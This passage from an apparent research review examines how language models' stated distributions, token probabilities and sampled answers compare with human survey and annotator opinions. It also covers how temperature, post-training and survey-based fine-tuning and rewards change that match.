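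Petridis and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate prompt what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's final number was 4.5 points from the original on average. Mistral 7B's was 27 points off, slightly worse than the 25-point average error it would get by always answering 50.

A model can interpret a word correctly and still use it misleadingly. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, asked GPT-4o to include phrases such as "almost certain" in its answers to science questions. For each phrase, they estimated the probability that best predicted whether the answer was right. For "almost certain", it was 0.68, while people interpret the phrase as 0.92. For "very likely", it was 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people.

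The exact values are doubtful. "Can" and "reasonable to assume" have the same value as "very likely" to three decimal places, and "likely" has a value of zero, which suggests that GPT-4o used some of the phrases too rarely for a reliable estimate. But if the value for "very likely" is even roughly right, a user who gives the phrase its ordinary meaning will trust many wrong answers. When Belem and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly to interpret such phrases, however, its interpretations were close to people's.

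## How the method of reading out the distribution changes the result

The percentages a model states for each answer can differ from the probabilities with which it gives those answers. Researchers have compared token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated distributions by asking the same model the same questions. Sampling did better in an early comparison on offensive language, but stated distributions did better in most later ones.

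### GPT-3.5 on offensive and abusive texts

Pavlovic and Poesio ran their 2024 experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. They took 101 texts from each of three datasets in which people had labelled whether each text was offensive or abusive. The first contains tweets about Brexit, the second, ConvAbuse, contains conversations between users and chatbots, and the third, MD-Agreement, contains tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 American election and Covid-19.

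For the sampling readout, the researchers asked the model for a yes-or-no answer ten times per text, at temperatures of 2, 0.8 and nearly 0. For the other two readouts, they averaged the token probabilities over repeated runs and asked the model to state a distribution. The table gives the average L1 distance from the distribution of the annotators' labels. This is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2.

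| | Brexit tweets | ConvAbuse | MD-Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the full dataset on which all annotators agreed | 69% | 86% | 42% |
| Stated distribution | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Sampling, temperature near 0 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Token probabilities | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.48–0.49 |

Stated distributions did much worse than the other readouts on every dataset. Pavlovic and Poesio also concluded that sampling at higher temperatures brought the model closer to people, but their results clearly support this only for MD-Agreement, where the distance fell from 0.51 to 0.44. On ConvAbuse the distance rose from 0.15 to 0.20, and on the Brexit tweets it hardly changed. The token probabilities gave almost the same result at every temperature, as expected if OpenAI's service calculates them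 before applying the temperature.

The stated distributions did badly partly because of the numbers the model tended to write. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, had found that GPT-3.5 tended to answer 80–20 or 20–80 when asked for a distribution. If every annotator calls a text harmless, a stated 80 per cent for "harmless" is at an L1 distance of 0.40 from their labels, even though the right label gets the larger share. A distribution estimated from ten samples that all come out "harmless" is at a distance of 0.

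This habit cannot fully explain the result. Each text in MD-Agreement has five labels, so an 80–20 answer that favours the majority label has a distance of either 0 or 0.40. The average distance was 0.71, so GPT-3.5 must often have favoured the minority label. In the earlier study it had called texts offensive too readily.

Pavlovic and Poesio also calculated an expected calibration error for the sampled answers and described the results as preliminary. The error fell slightly as the temperature rose, for instance from 0.99 to 0.92 on MD-Agreement. But an error of 0.99 would mean that the model was almost always certain and almost always wrong, which the other results rule out. On ConvAbuse, the error was also 0.99 at the lowest temperature, yet the average total variation distance from the annotators was only 0.08. That distance is at least 0.5 whenever the model is certain of the minority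 label, so the model can have been certain of that label on no more than about 16 per cent of the texts. The reported figures therefore cannot be calibration errors in the usual sense, and they are not good evidence that a higher temperature improves calibration.

### Why temperature cannot repair a wrong order

Suppose that two answers have probabilities p and q at a temperature of 1. At temperature T, the ratio between them becomes

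(p/q)^(1/T)

If a model gives one answer a higher probability than another, it does so at every temperature. When people favour a different answer from the model, raising the temperature can therefore only bring the model closer to an even split.

The table applies this to a model that gives "harmless" a probability of 90 per cent at a temperature of 1. The last three columns give the model's total variation distance from three invented groups of readers.

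| Temperature | Model's "harmless" | All readers say "harmless" | 60% say "harmless" | 30% say "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| No upper limit | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

When only 30 per cent of readers say "harmless", the distance never falls below 0.20, which is the score of a model that gives both labels equal probability whatever the text. A study could report the drop from 0.60 to 0.45 as better alignment, although the model still gives the wrong label three times the probability of the right one.

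A single temperature also cannot suit every text, because raising it from 1 to 2 helps where readers disagree but hurts where they are unanimous. This probably explains why Pavlovic and Poesio found that a high temperature helped on the dataset with the least annotator agreement and hurt on the one with the most.

Meister and colleagues used the survey answers to choose the temperature, which favored the method as much as possible. The average total variation distance from those answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273 for GPT-4, but only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama 3 70B. An even split across the answer options scored 0.363 on the same questions. A high enough temperature would have brought Llama close to that score, so the search presumably covered a limited range, and the Llama result may understate what temperature could do. GPT-4's large improvement suggests that its token probabilities often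 ranked the answers in roughly the right order but were far too concentrated.

### Results that favour stated distributions

Meister and colleagues' benchmark used contested items from American polls, items on which countries disagree, and a new survey of how likely people were to read each of 235 books. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and in half the conditions also showed the group's answers to five similar questions. The models either stated the percentages, wrote a string of 30 simulated answers, or gave one answer whose token probabilities the researchers recorded. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers.

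| | Stated distribution | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Even split, for comparison | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

All three models' token probabilities were further from the groups' answers than an even split across the options, but the distributions they stated were closer than an even split. On the American polls and the books, GPT-4's stated distributions were also closer to the groups' answers (a distance of 0.204) than the guesses of crowdworkers who did the same task (0.250).

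Meister and colleagues' coin-toss experiment shows that the readout method alone can cause such errors. Although the prompt gave the odds, the token probabilities for heads and tails were far from them. Asking for the distribution directly, or for a string of 30 tosses, gave results much closer to the odds.

Part of the gap between stating and simulating is sampling error. Even 30 answers drawn from the group's true distribution would lie an average distance of 0.115 from it. If this error is independent of the model's other errors, the two should combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. GPT-3.5 would then score about 0.313 on simulated answers, close to its actual score of 0.318, so small samples could account for nearly all of its gap. Claude Opus would score 0.254, but its actual score was 0.325, so it was worse at simulating a distribution than at stating one even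 after allowing for sampling error.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the profiles of real survey participants, and asked for either one answer or a probability for each option. On the General Social Survey, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the public's answers was 0.056–0.090 with single answers and 0.011–0.023 with stated probabilities. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04, excluding the smallest model, which failed to give a valid distribution 85 per cent of the time. But on the General Social Survey, stated probabilities hardly helped the two Claude models predict each participant's answer, so the improvement was mostly in the overall distribution of answers.

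*Survey Response Generation* reports the largest comparison, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open models to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Its results favour stated distributions for matching how groups answered, and single answers restricted to the listed options for predicting individuals. The study also measured how often a simulated person's answer stayed the same when the order and labelling of the options changed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with stated distributions and 0.74 with restricted single answers.

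Repeated sampling can also miss most of the possible answers when there are many. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B named only two places when asked 300 times for a single destination for a flight from Indianapolis, but 35 when asked once for a distribution. A longer list is not necessarily more accurate, and the paper compared the readouts with the model's own stated distribution, not with travellers' choices.

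### A confound in 120 comparisons

For annotated texts, the broadest evidence comes from Ni and colleagues, who compared distributions stated by the model with distributions estimated from ten sampled answers per text. They tested 120 settings, which combined four model sizes, five datasets, three ways of reasoning, and prompts with and without examples. Stated distributions were closer to the distribution of annotators' labels in 92.5 per cent of settings on randomly chosen texts and in 98.3 per cent on divisive ones. They were also better at identifying which texts annotators would disagree about in 95 per cent of settings. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label, with stated distributions doing better in only 28.3 per cent of comparisons.

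However, in one prompt the researchers asked what percentage of annotators would apply the label, while in the sampling prompt they asked how the majority would label the text. If a model can predict that annotators split 60–40, it should answer the sampling prompt with the majority label all ten times. The researchers would record these correct answers as 100–0, an error of 40 points. On the divisive texts, where the minority share was between a third and a half, a model that answered perfectly would have an error of 33 to 50 points. The 98.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence that models cannot simulate varied annotators. A fair test would be to ask the model for the label that one randomly chosen annotator gave.

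### Possible reasons for the reversal

GPT-3.5's age cannot by itself explain why Pavlovic and Poesio found the opposite of what the later studies found. Meister and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, and its stated distributions were much closer to people's answers than its token probabilities were.

The share of unanimous texts probably matters more. Pavlovic and Poesio attributed the advantage of sampling mainly to texts on which all the annotators agreed, where a model that always gives the same answer can score perfectly. Meister and colleagues chose questions that divide people, and on those a distribution that put everything on the group's most common answer had an average distance of 0.712, about twice that of an even split. But the share of unanimous texts cannot be the whole explanation either, because stated distributions also did better on Ni and colleagues' random samples,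 which included many texts that annotators agreed about, where asking for the majority label should do no harm.

L1 and total variation distance always rank two-label results in the same order, so the choice between them does not explain the reversal. On MD-Agreement, however, comparing entropy instead of distance does change the result. GPT-3.5's stated distributions had a smaller average entropy error (0.27) than samples at the two lower temperatures (0.30 and 0.31), even though they were much further from the annotators' labels. They showed roughly the right amount of disagreement but often gave the wrong label the higher probability.

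No study has tested the effect of the prompts separately. Pavlovic and Poesio told the model to act as an expert who considers multiple worldviews, whereas Meister and colleagues named a group and showed examples of the answer format. Researchers could settle much of this by running GPT-3.5 and a current model on the same texts with both sets of prompts, with separate scores for texts on which annotators all agreed and texts that divided them.

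### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but whether this helps them estimate disagreement seems to depend on their training. Ni and colleagues found that asking ordinary post-trained models to reason first brought their stated distributions closer to the annotators' in 72 per cent of settings on random texts and 70 per cent on divisive ones. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did better than ordinary models in only 18 per cent of settings on divisive texts.

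The second result looks less severe when measured by average error. When the prompt contained no examples, the models trained on checkable problems did worse on all five datasets than ordinary models that reasoned first, but on four of them they did better than ordinary models that answered immediately. With examples, they did worse than both on four datasets. The researchers also made these models reason for longer by replacing the end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait". This technique improves results in mathematics but rarely made a significant difference here.

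Studies differ on whether reasoning makes simulated survey answers less varied. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that explicit reasoning narrowed the distribution of answers and made it match people's answers less well, apparently because the reasoning committed the model to one justification. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that reasoning made little difference to the accuracy or variety of the models' answers. *Survey Response Generation* found that reasoning did not consistently improve the match with people's answers.

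Reasoning also changes what token probabilities measure. Suppose that 70 per cent of a model's possible chains of reasoning argue for "yes" and the rest for "no", and that after each chain it gives the answer it has argued for a probability of 99 per cent. Its overall probability of "yes" is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70

But a researcher who reads the token probabilities after one chain will see either 99 per cent or 1 per cent. To recover the 70 per cent, the researcher has to generate many chains and average their probabilities.

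### When the two readouts favour different answers

Stated distributions and token probabilities can differ in their most likely answer as well as in their spread. In *Speak vs. Know*, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared the two on the World Values Survey with three open models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They call the stated distribution the model's knowledge and the token probabilities its behaviour. When the prompt asked for the answers of people in a particular country, the most likely answer differed between the two on about 37 per cent of the questions.

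The researchers also measured the normalised entropy of the answers when the prompt didn't name a country. This measure reaches its maximum of 1 when answers are spread evenly across the options, and people's answers averaged 0.77. The models looked much less divided than people when measured by their token probabilities, which had entropies of 0.17 to 0.51, but slightly more divided when measured by their stated distributions, at 0.83 to 0.87.

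When a country was named, the stated distributions had higher alignment scores (0.84 to 0.88) than the token probabilities (0.77 to 0.80), almost entirely because of their spread. Liu and colleagues also scored how close each readout's most likely answer was to the most common human answer on the scale. The stated distributions scored 0.77 to 0.81 and the token probabilities 0.75 to 0.81, and for Llama the token probabilities did better. The stated distributions, which supposedly hold the model's knowledge, were therefore hardly better at identifying the most common answer in a country.

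The 37 per cent figure probably overstates how far a model's "knowledge" contradicts its "behaviour". The prompts differed, as one asked the model to simulate a typical respondent's answer and the other asked for the distribution of answers. Also, the most likely answer in a nearly even distribution may lead by only a point or two, so a small change in the stated numbers can put another answer first. It would help to know how often the readouts disagree when both put one answer clearly ahead.

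### What mixing the two readouts achieves

Liu and colleagues propose to combine the readouts in a weighted average:

mixture = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated distribution

They choose w to minimise the mixture's total variation distance from the stated distribution plus a penalty, weighted by λ, that applies when the mixture and the token probabilities have different most likely answers. They judge the result by its "net utility", which is the share of questions on which the mixture and the token probabilities have the same most likely answer, minus the mixture's total variation distance from people's answers.

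Across six models and three datasets, the mixture agreed with the token probabilities on 95.6 per cent of questions, compared with 71.6 per cent for the stated distribution alone. But the mixture was a worse estimate of human opinion, with an average distance from people's answers of 0.338, compared with 0.288 for the stated distribution. Its net utility was still higher because that measure goes up when a distribution agrees with the model's own most likely answer.

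An invented question with four options shows how far the measure can depart from human opinion. The weight on the token probabilities is 0.2.

| | A | B | C | D | Distance from survey | Likeliest answer matches token probabilities | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0.55 | Yes | 0.45 |
| Stated distribution | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.05 | No | −0.05 |
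| Mixture | 40% | 35% | 17% | 8% | 0.15 | Yes | 0.85 |
| Survey's own figures | 25% | 45% | 20% | 10% | 0 | No | 0 |

A model that reproduced the survey exactly would have a net utility of 0, while token probabilities that are wrong about more than half the answers have a net utility of 0.45. A high net utility therefore cannot show that a distribution represents people.

The mixture's entropy averaged 0.73, closer to people's 0.75 than that of either readout. But the distance from people's distribution also rose, so some of the probability must have moved to the wrong answers.

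The best evidence that mixing does more than raise alignment scores comes from a separate test of knowledge about everyday life in 11 countries and regions. If alignment scores reflect what a model knows about a country, they should be higher for countries where the model does better on this test. Across six models and two question types, this correlation was stronger for the mixture than for the stated distribution in 10 of 12 cases. Mixing also moved Mongolia down from its surprisingly high place in the country ranking. But the 12 correlations are not independent, because they all use the same 11 places, and a model that knows what people eat at festivals may not know what they think about politics.

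It is also unclear who would use the mixture. A company that wants simulated respondents could have the model state the percentages and then draw answers from them with a random-number generator, as Meister and colleagues suggest. Those answers would be closer to people's than answers drawn from the mixture. A company that wants to know what its assistant will say at a temperature of 0 needs only the most likely answer, which it can get by asking the model. Mixing makes the two readouts agree more often on the most likely answer, but it does not show whose opinions either readout represents.

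### Which claims each readout can support

The phrase "the model's output distribution" can refer to several distributions, but token probabilities and repeated samples can both estimate the same one. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that the two estimates converge as the number of samples grows if the prompt is the same, the temperature is 1 and the software does not exclude unlikely tokens. At the point where the model commits to an answer, its chance of choosing an option is that option's rescaled token probability. Averaging this probability over everything the model might write before that point gives the expected share of samples in which it chooses the option.

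Token probabilities give the share of a model's answers that go to an option more precisely than counting sampled answers does. If the true share is 55 per cent, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 16 percentage points. In Sun and Zhang's test, in which a model simulated shoppers' reactions to prices, token probabilities reached sufficient accuracy with as little as one-twentieth of the computation needed for counting answers.

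Both readouts are evidence of how a model will answer a given prompt. To estimate how often its assistant will tell users that the government should do a great deal about income gaps, a company should sample answers at the temperature its service uses, with the prompt its users see. A researcher who wants to treat these frequencies as the share of a population that holds each opinion must separately compare them with that population's answers.

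Researchers can use a stated distribution to test how well a model estimates a named group's answers, as they would check a well-read person's guess about a poll. A model may estimate Republican opinion well and still never express a Republican view to its users. Pham, Qu and colleagues warn in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* that stated distributions are often miscalibrated, that token probabilities can change with the wording or format of the options, and that sampling is expensive and its results depend on the settings.

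None of the three readouts measures how uncertain the model's estimate is, since a model with good information and one with very little can both give 50 per cent. A researcher could also ask for a margin of error, but would then have to check whether the true shares fall inside the stated margins as often as they should.

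## How post-training changes the distribution, and attempts to train it toward human opinion

Post-training tends to make a model better at stating how a population would answer and worse at producing answers that vary as the population's do. Grief-Albert and colleagues found this in 2026 by comparing three open base models with their post-trained versions on 59 four-option Pew questions about economics.

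Each model received every question in seven versions, one with no group named and one for each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people. In the emulation task, the model answered 100 times in free text as an individual, and in the estimation task it stated the percentages. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers.

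| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | 0.142 |
| Even split, for comparison | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The base model emulated people more closely than the post-trained models did in all 21 comparisons. The post-trained models' answers to the same question also shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as the base models' answers did, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Either a small reward gap in preference training or the selection of a single Assistant character could cause this repetition.

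The prompts might also have contributed. When the researchers named a group, they told the post-trained models to answer as a person with that attribute would, which could be taken as a request for the most typical answer. But the post-trained models still did worse when the researchers named no group and asked for responses reflecting the full range of American opinion. Their distances were 0.29 to 0.45, compared with 0.24 to 0.25 for the base models.

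Base models also understated the differences between groups, placing them about 70 per cent as far apart as in the survey, while post-trained models exaggerated the differences, placing groups about twice as far apart. A model that doubles every difference is no more accurate than one that gives every group the survey average. The base models also ranked the distances between pairs of groups more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 compared with 0.35 to 0.59. The 70 per cent figure is probably too high, because only about 80 of every 100 base-model answers were usable, and chance alone would make two batches of 80 answers from the same distribution differ by about 0.1 on average.

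The base models emulated people better than the post-trained models did, but not well. They beat an even split in only 11 of 21 cases, including all six with Democrats or very liberal people and none of the six with Republicans or very conservative people. Most of that contrast arose because the even split was further from Democrats' answers (0.325) than from Republicans' (0.250), since Democrats agreed more with one another on these questions. The base models' errors differed less, averaging 0.25 for Democrats and 0.29 for Republicans. The base models beat the even split in 20 of 21 cases on the Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors.

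Claude Opus 4.6 had a clearer political gap. Its stated distributions were a distance of 0.12 from very liberal people's answers and 0.17 from very conservative people's, although an even split across the answer options was much closer to the conservatives' answers than to the liberals'. No one outside Anthropic can test the base version of this model, so it is unknown whether the most capable models show the same trade-off between emulation and estimation.

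An earlier paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), also found that base models' answers were closer to people's than post-trained models' answers were, in 23 of 24 comparisons. It measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between models' and people's answers on international opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire. The distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 for the base version of Gemma 7B and 0.52 for the post-trained version. Because the tests were multiple-choice, some of the base models' advantage may have come from flat distributions, which are close to a divided population's answers whatever the model has learned. Grief-Albert and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because their free-text method removes the bias towards particular answer letters.

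### Fine-tuning on survey shares

If training can move a model's distribution away from a population's, more training might move it back. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tried this with the results of opinion polls. Each training prompt describes one group and asks one survey question. Software reads the model's probabilities q for the answer letters and compares them with the shares p of the group that chose each answer:

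loss = Σ p ln (p/q)

This is the same KL divergence as in ordinary next-token training, except that p comes from a known group of people instead of a collection of texts.

Suppose the group splits 35, 30, 20 and 15 per cent over the four answers about income gaps, and the model gives them 55, 30, 10 and 5. The slope of the loss with respect to each answer's score is the model's probability minus the group's share, q − p, or 0.20, 0, −0.10 and −0.10. A training step moves each score against its slope, so it lowers the score for "a great deal", leaves "a fair amount" alone and raises the other two. The slopes reach zero when the model's probabilities equal the group's shares.

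Suh and colleagues trained four base models on 3,229 Pew questions and the answers 22 American groups gave to each. They then tested them on about 500 contested questions from OpinionQA, which come from other Pew polls, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance for the largest model. The last row shows how far a new sample of the same respondents would be from the original one, which is roughly the best score a model could get.

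| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B with its best persona prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| New sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On OpinionQA, the persona prompt closed 27 per cent of the gap in accuracy between predicting an even split and using a new sample of people, and fine-tuning closed 57 per cent. Results were similar on a second survey organisation's questions, so the model had not just learned one pollster's style.

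Such an improvement could come from learning the usual shape of survey answers without learning anything about groups. Suh and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B. They named one education level in the prompt and compared the model's answers with those of people at another level. After fine-tuning, but not before, the mismatch grew as the two levels became further apart, as it does between real groups. The training data covered only two education groups, so the model had generalised to the others. Fine-tuning also helped about as much for age groups, which were absent from the training data, as for the groups in it.

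Fine-tuning greatly improved Llama 2 7B Chat, a post-trained model, but its answers remained further from people's than those of the fine-tuned base model, especially on the General Social Survey. This suggests that survey training of this size does not fully undo the effect of post-training. More data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the questions produced about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, to reduce its distance on OpinionQA from 0.096 to 0.07.

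### Rewards based on a whole group's answers

Suh and colleagues' loss applies to the model's probabilities at a single token. Reinforcement learning can train a model that reasons before it answers, but the usual reward, one point for an answer that matches a real respondent's, favours the wrong distribution. If 60 per cent of a group say yes and the model says yes with probability q, its expected reward is

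0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, so the reward pushes the model to make the whole group say yes.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, added a reward that depends on what the simulated group has answered so far. During training, software keeps a running average of how often the model chooses each answer when it simulates members of a group. For options without an order, the added reward is

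share of real people who chose the answer − model's running share for it

Suppose 60 per cent of Republicans say yes to a question, but the model's simulated Republicans have said yes 80 per cent of the time. Another "yes" then gets a reward of −0.2, and a "no" gets +0.2. Once the shares match, both rewards are zero. For ordered options, the formula uses running totals of the shares, as the Wasserstein distance does. Ma and colleagues kept the one-point reward for matching the individual respondent and added a small reward for correct formatting.

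They trained Qwen3 4B on 174 OpinionQA questions and tested it on 65 others. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the model's differences from the overall result for each group and the same differences among people.

| Method | Correct individual answers | Jensen–Shannon divergence from groups | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overall shares, given to every group | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
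| Qwen3 4B before training | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on group shares | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Reward for individual accuracy | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Reward for accuracy and group shares | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |

Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, the new reward reduced the divergence by about 15 per cent, and by 34.5 per cent on the questions used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy overall. Most of the information about group differences was already in the untrained model, whose correlation was 0.23. Training with the accuracy reward alone raised the correlation to 0.31, and adding the group reward raised it only to 0.33.

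The way the training combines the rewards may explain the modest improvement. For each respondent and question, the model produces eight answers, and software rescales their rewards to a standard spread. When a question has only two options and all eight answers are correctly formatted, rescaling preserves only which option earned more. An answer earns a full point for matching the respondent, and the group reward can outweigh that point only if the model's share is wrong by more than 50 percentage points. On questions with more options, the group reward can still influence which non-matching answers the model favours.

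The first row of the table shows the risk of measuring success by divergence alone. It gives every group the same overall shares, so it contains no information about how groups differ, yet it has by far the lowest divergence. This method can't be used to forecast because it requires the real results of the test questions, but a trained model that ignored the group in its prompt could score well in the same way.

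Fine-tuning on group shares came close to doing this in Ma and colleagues' test, which seems to contradict Suh and colleagues' result for education levels. The results probably differ because the training methods did. Suh and colleagues named one group in each prompt and trained the model on that group's answers. Ma and colleagues described a respondent by up to 12 characteristics, but trained the model on the shares of just one of the respondent's groups, drawn at random. A Republican woman from the South might count as a woman in one example and as a Southerner in another. If Republicans are 26 points above the average on a question and her other groups are all at the average, the training target for her profile averages only 2 points above it. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence against fine-tuning on survey shares as Suh and colleagues did it.

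### Tying stated confidence to annotators' agreement

Developers can also train the confidence a model states in its answer. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* describes a two-phase method for texts that several annotators have labelled, such as posts that may be offensive. The model writes a label, a short rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The target for the confidence is the share of annotators who chose the majority label.

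The first phase is supervised fine-tuning, with a separate loss for each part of the output:

loss = (C − 0.4) × label loss + 0.1 × (1.1 − C) × rationale loss + confidence loss

When annotators are unanimous, C is 1, and the weights are 0.6 on the label and 0.01 on the rationale. When they split three to two, C is 0.6, and the weights are 0.2 and 0.05. The model therefore learns mostly which label to give from clear texts, and learns more from divisive texts about how to explain why people might disagree.

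The second phase is reinforcement learning. One reward depends on another model's rating of the rationale. The other converts the label and confidence into a distribution and compares it with the annotators':

reward = 1 − total variation distance

Suppose three of five annotators call a post offensive. Answering "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6 receives the full reward of 1. Answering "offensive" with a confidence of 0.9 receives 0.7, less than the 0.8 for answering with the minority label, "harmless", at 0.6.

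In a test on tweets with Qwen3 8B, the average distance from the annotators fell from 0.27 before training to 0.16 after both phases, and accuracy against the majority label rose from 67 to 84 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on majority labels reduced the distance to 0.20. Adding rationales and confidence scores, without the special weights or rewards, reduced it to 0.17, so most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from giving the model a confidence target. The correlation with the annotators' distributions rose to 0.75, but the correlation also rises when the model gets the majority label right, so it overstates how well the model recognises disagreement.

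What the model learned about disagreement transferred weakly to other tasks. After training on offensive tweets, the correlation on sarcasm was 0.348, almost the same as the 0.344 before training. Accuracy on sarcasm rose from 49 to 75 per cent, but about three quarters of the texts in that dataset are not sarcastic, so a model could get a similar score by always answering "not sarcastic". Training on sarcasm lowered the correlation on offensive tweets from 0.58 to 0.53.

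A user would also be wrong to treat the trained confidence as the chance that the label is correct. Suppose a post contains slang the model hardly knows, and all annotators would agree about its meaning. The model's information implies a 70 per cent chance that they all say "offensive" and a 30 per cent chance that they all say "harmless". If it answers "offensive" with confidence c, the expected reward is

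0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.4c

The expected reward is highest when the model's confidence, c, is 1. Because the annotators would agree with one another, the reward encourages complete confidence in a label that has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. A penalty based on squared error would make 0.7 the best answer, but users could not tell whether that 0.7 meant the model was unsure of the label or expected annotators to split 70–30. To warn users about likely errors, developers would still need the separate measure of model doubt that Baan and colleagues proposed.

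### Transfer to new topics and tasks

Training on surveys is most useful if it carries over to new subjects, because few polls cover the questions that people will ask next year. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small post-trained model. On OpinionQA, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 before training. Fine-tuning on 70 per cent of the questions reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

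Jo also tried changing only the temperature. The best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, and the best temperature for each question, chosen using the real answers, reduced it to 0.11. Fine-tuning therefore came close to the best result possible from changing temperature, without needing the answers to the test questions. But a single temperature, which contains no information about any opinion, achieved more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

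Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time, including religion, politics and the environment, and tested it on the others. The match with people improved in all but one of the combinations. Some of the largest gains came from training on politics and Covid-19 and testing on trust in institutions, and from training on technology companies and testing on the culture surrounding technology. Jo attributes the improvement to correlations between opinions on related topics, which fits these pairs. But the model could also have improved on almost every combination because it learned to spread its answers more, which can help on any topic. Adjusting the temperature for each topic before comparing the models would help to separate these explanations.

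Training on opinion surveys also had side effects. The model became less accurate and less certain on most of the MMLU exam subjects that Jo checked. Jo suspects that training it to divide its probability among answer letters made it less decisive when only one letter was correct. A second version, trained on short answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, improved on MMLU but became worse at creative writing. It cut off about a third of its stories and told jokes without their punchlines, probably because all its training answers were a few words long. These effects may be smaller in larger models, or if developers mix survey questions with other training examples.

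### What a match with the training survey establishes

When developers train a model's probabilities to match a survey, they decide whose opinions those probabilities represent on the survey's questions. A close match on those questions shows that the training worked, but claims about the group's opinions on other questions must be tested on questions withheld from training, as in Suh and colleagues' test on the General Social Survey. How well the model represents a population also depends on the survey data. Ma and colleagues trained on unweighted answers, so their targets describe the participants in Pew's panel, who may differ from the American public.

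The match may also be limited to one kind of prompt. After training the model on OpinionQA, Jo asked it eight ordinary questions, including what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each. Jo saw no difference from the replies before training. This was an informal reading of one small model's replies, but it suggests that a model can learn to divide its probability among answer letters as Americans would and still talk about politics as it did before. A company that advertised such a model as representative would need to test it in the kinds of conversations its users have.

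### Which distribution to aim at

A company that simulates survey respondents wants its model to match the population it is studying. It is less clear that a general assistant should match any population's distribution of opinions. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could be pluralistic, and the example about income gaps shows how much they differ.

An Overton-pluralistic assistant would give all the reasonable answers in one response, from "a great deal" to "nothing at all", with the case for each. A steerable one would answer from whichever perspective the user or developer chose, such as a libertarian's or a trade unionist's. A distributionally pluralistic one would give each answer as often as people in a stated population do. If the public splits 35, 30, 20 and 15 per cent between these answers, 15 users in every 100 would be told that the government should do nothing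 at all, and they would not be told that other users got different answers.

Distributional pluralism suits simulations and studies of culture. Sorensen and colleagues note that it would reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless developers first excluded some answers as unreasonable. They leave open which population would be the target for a general model such as ChatGPT.

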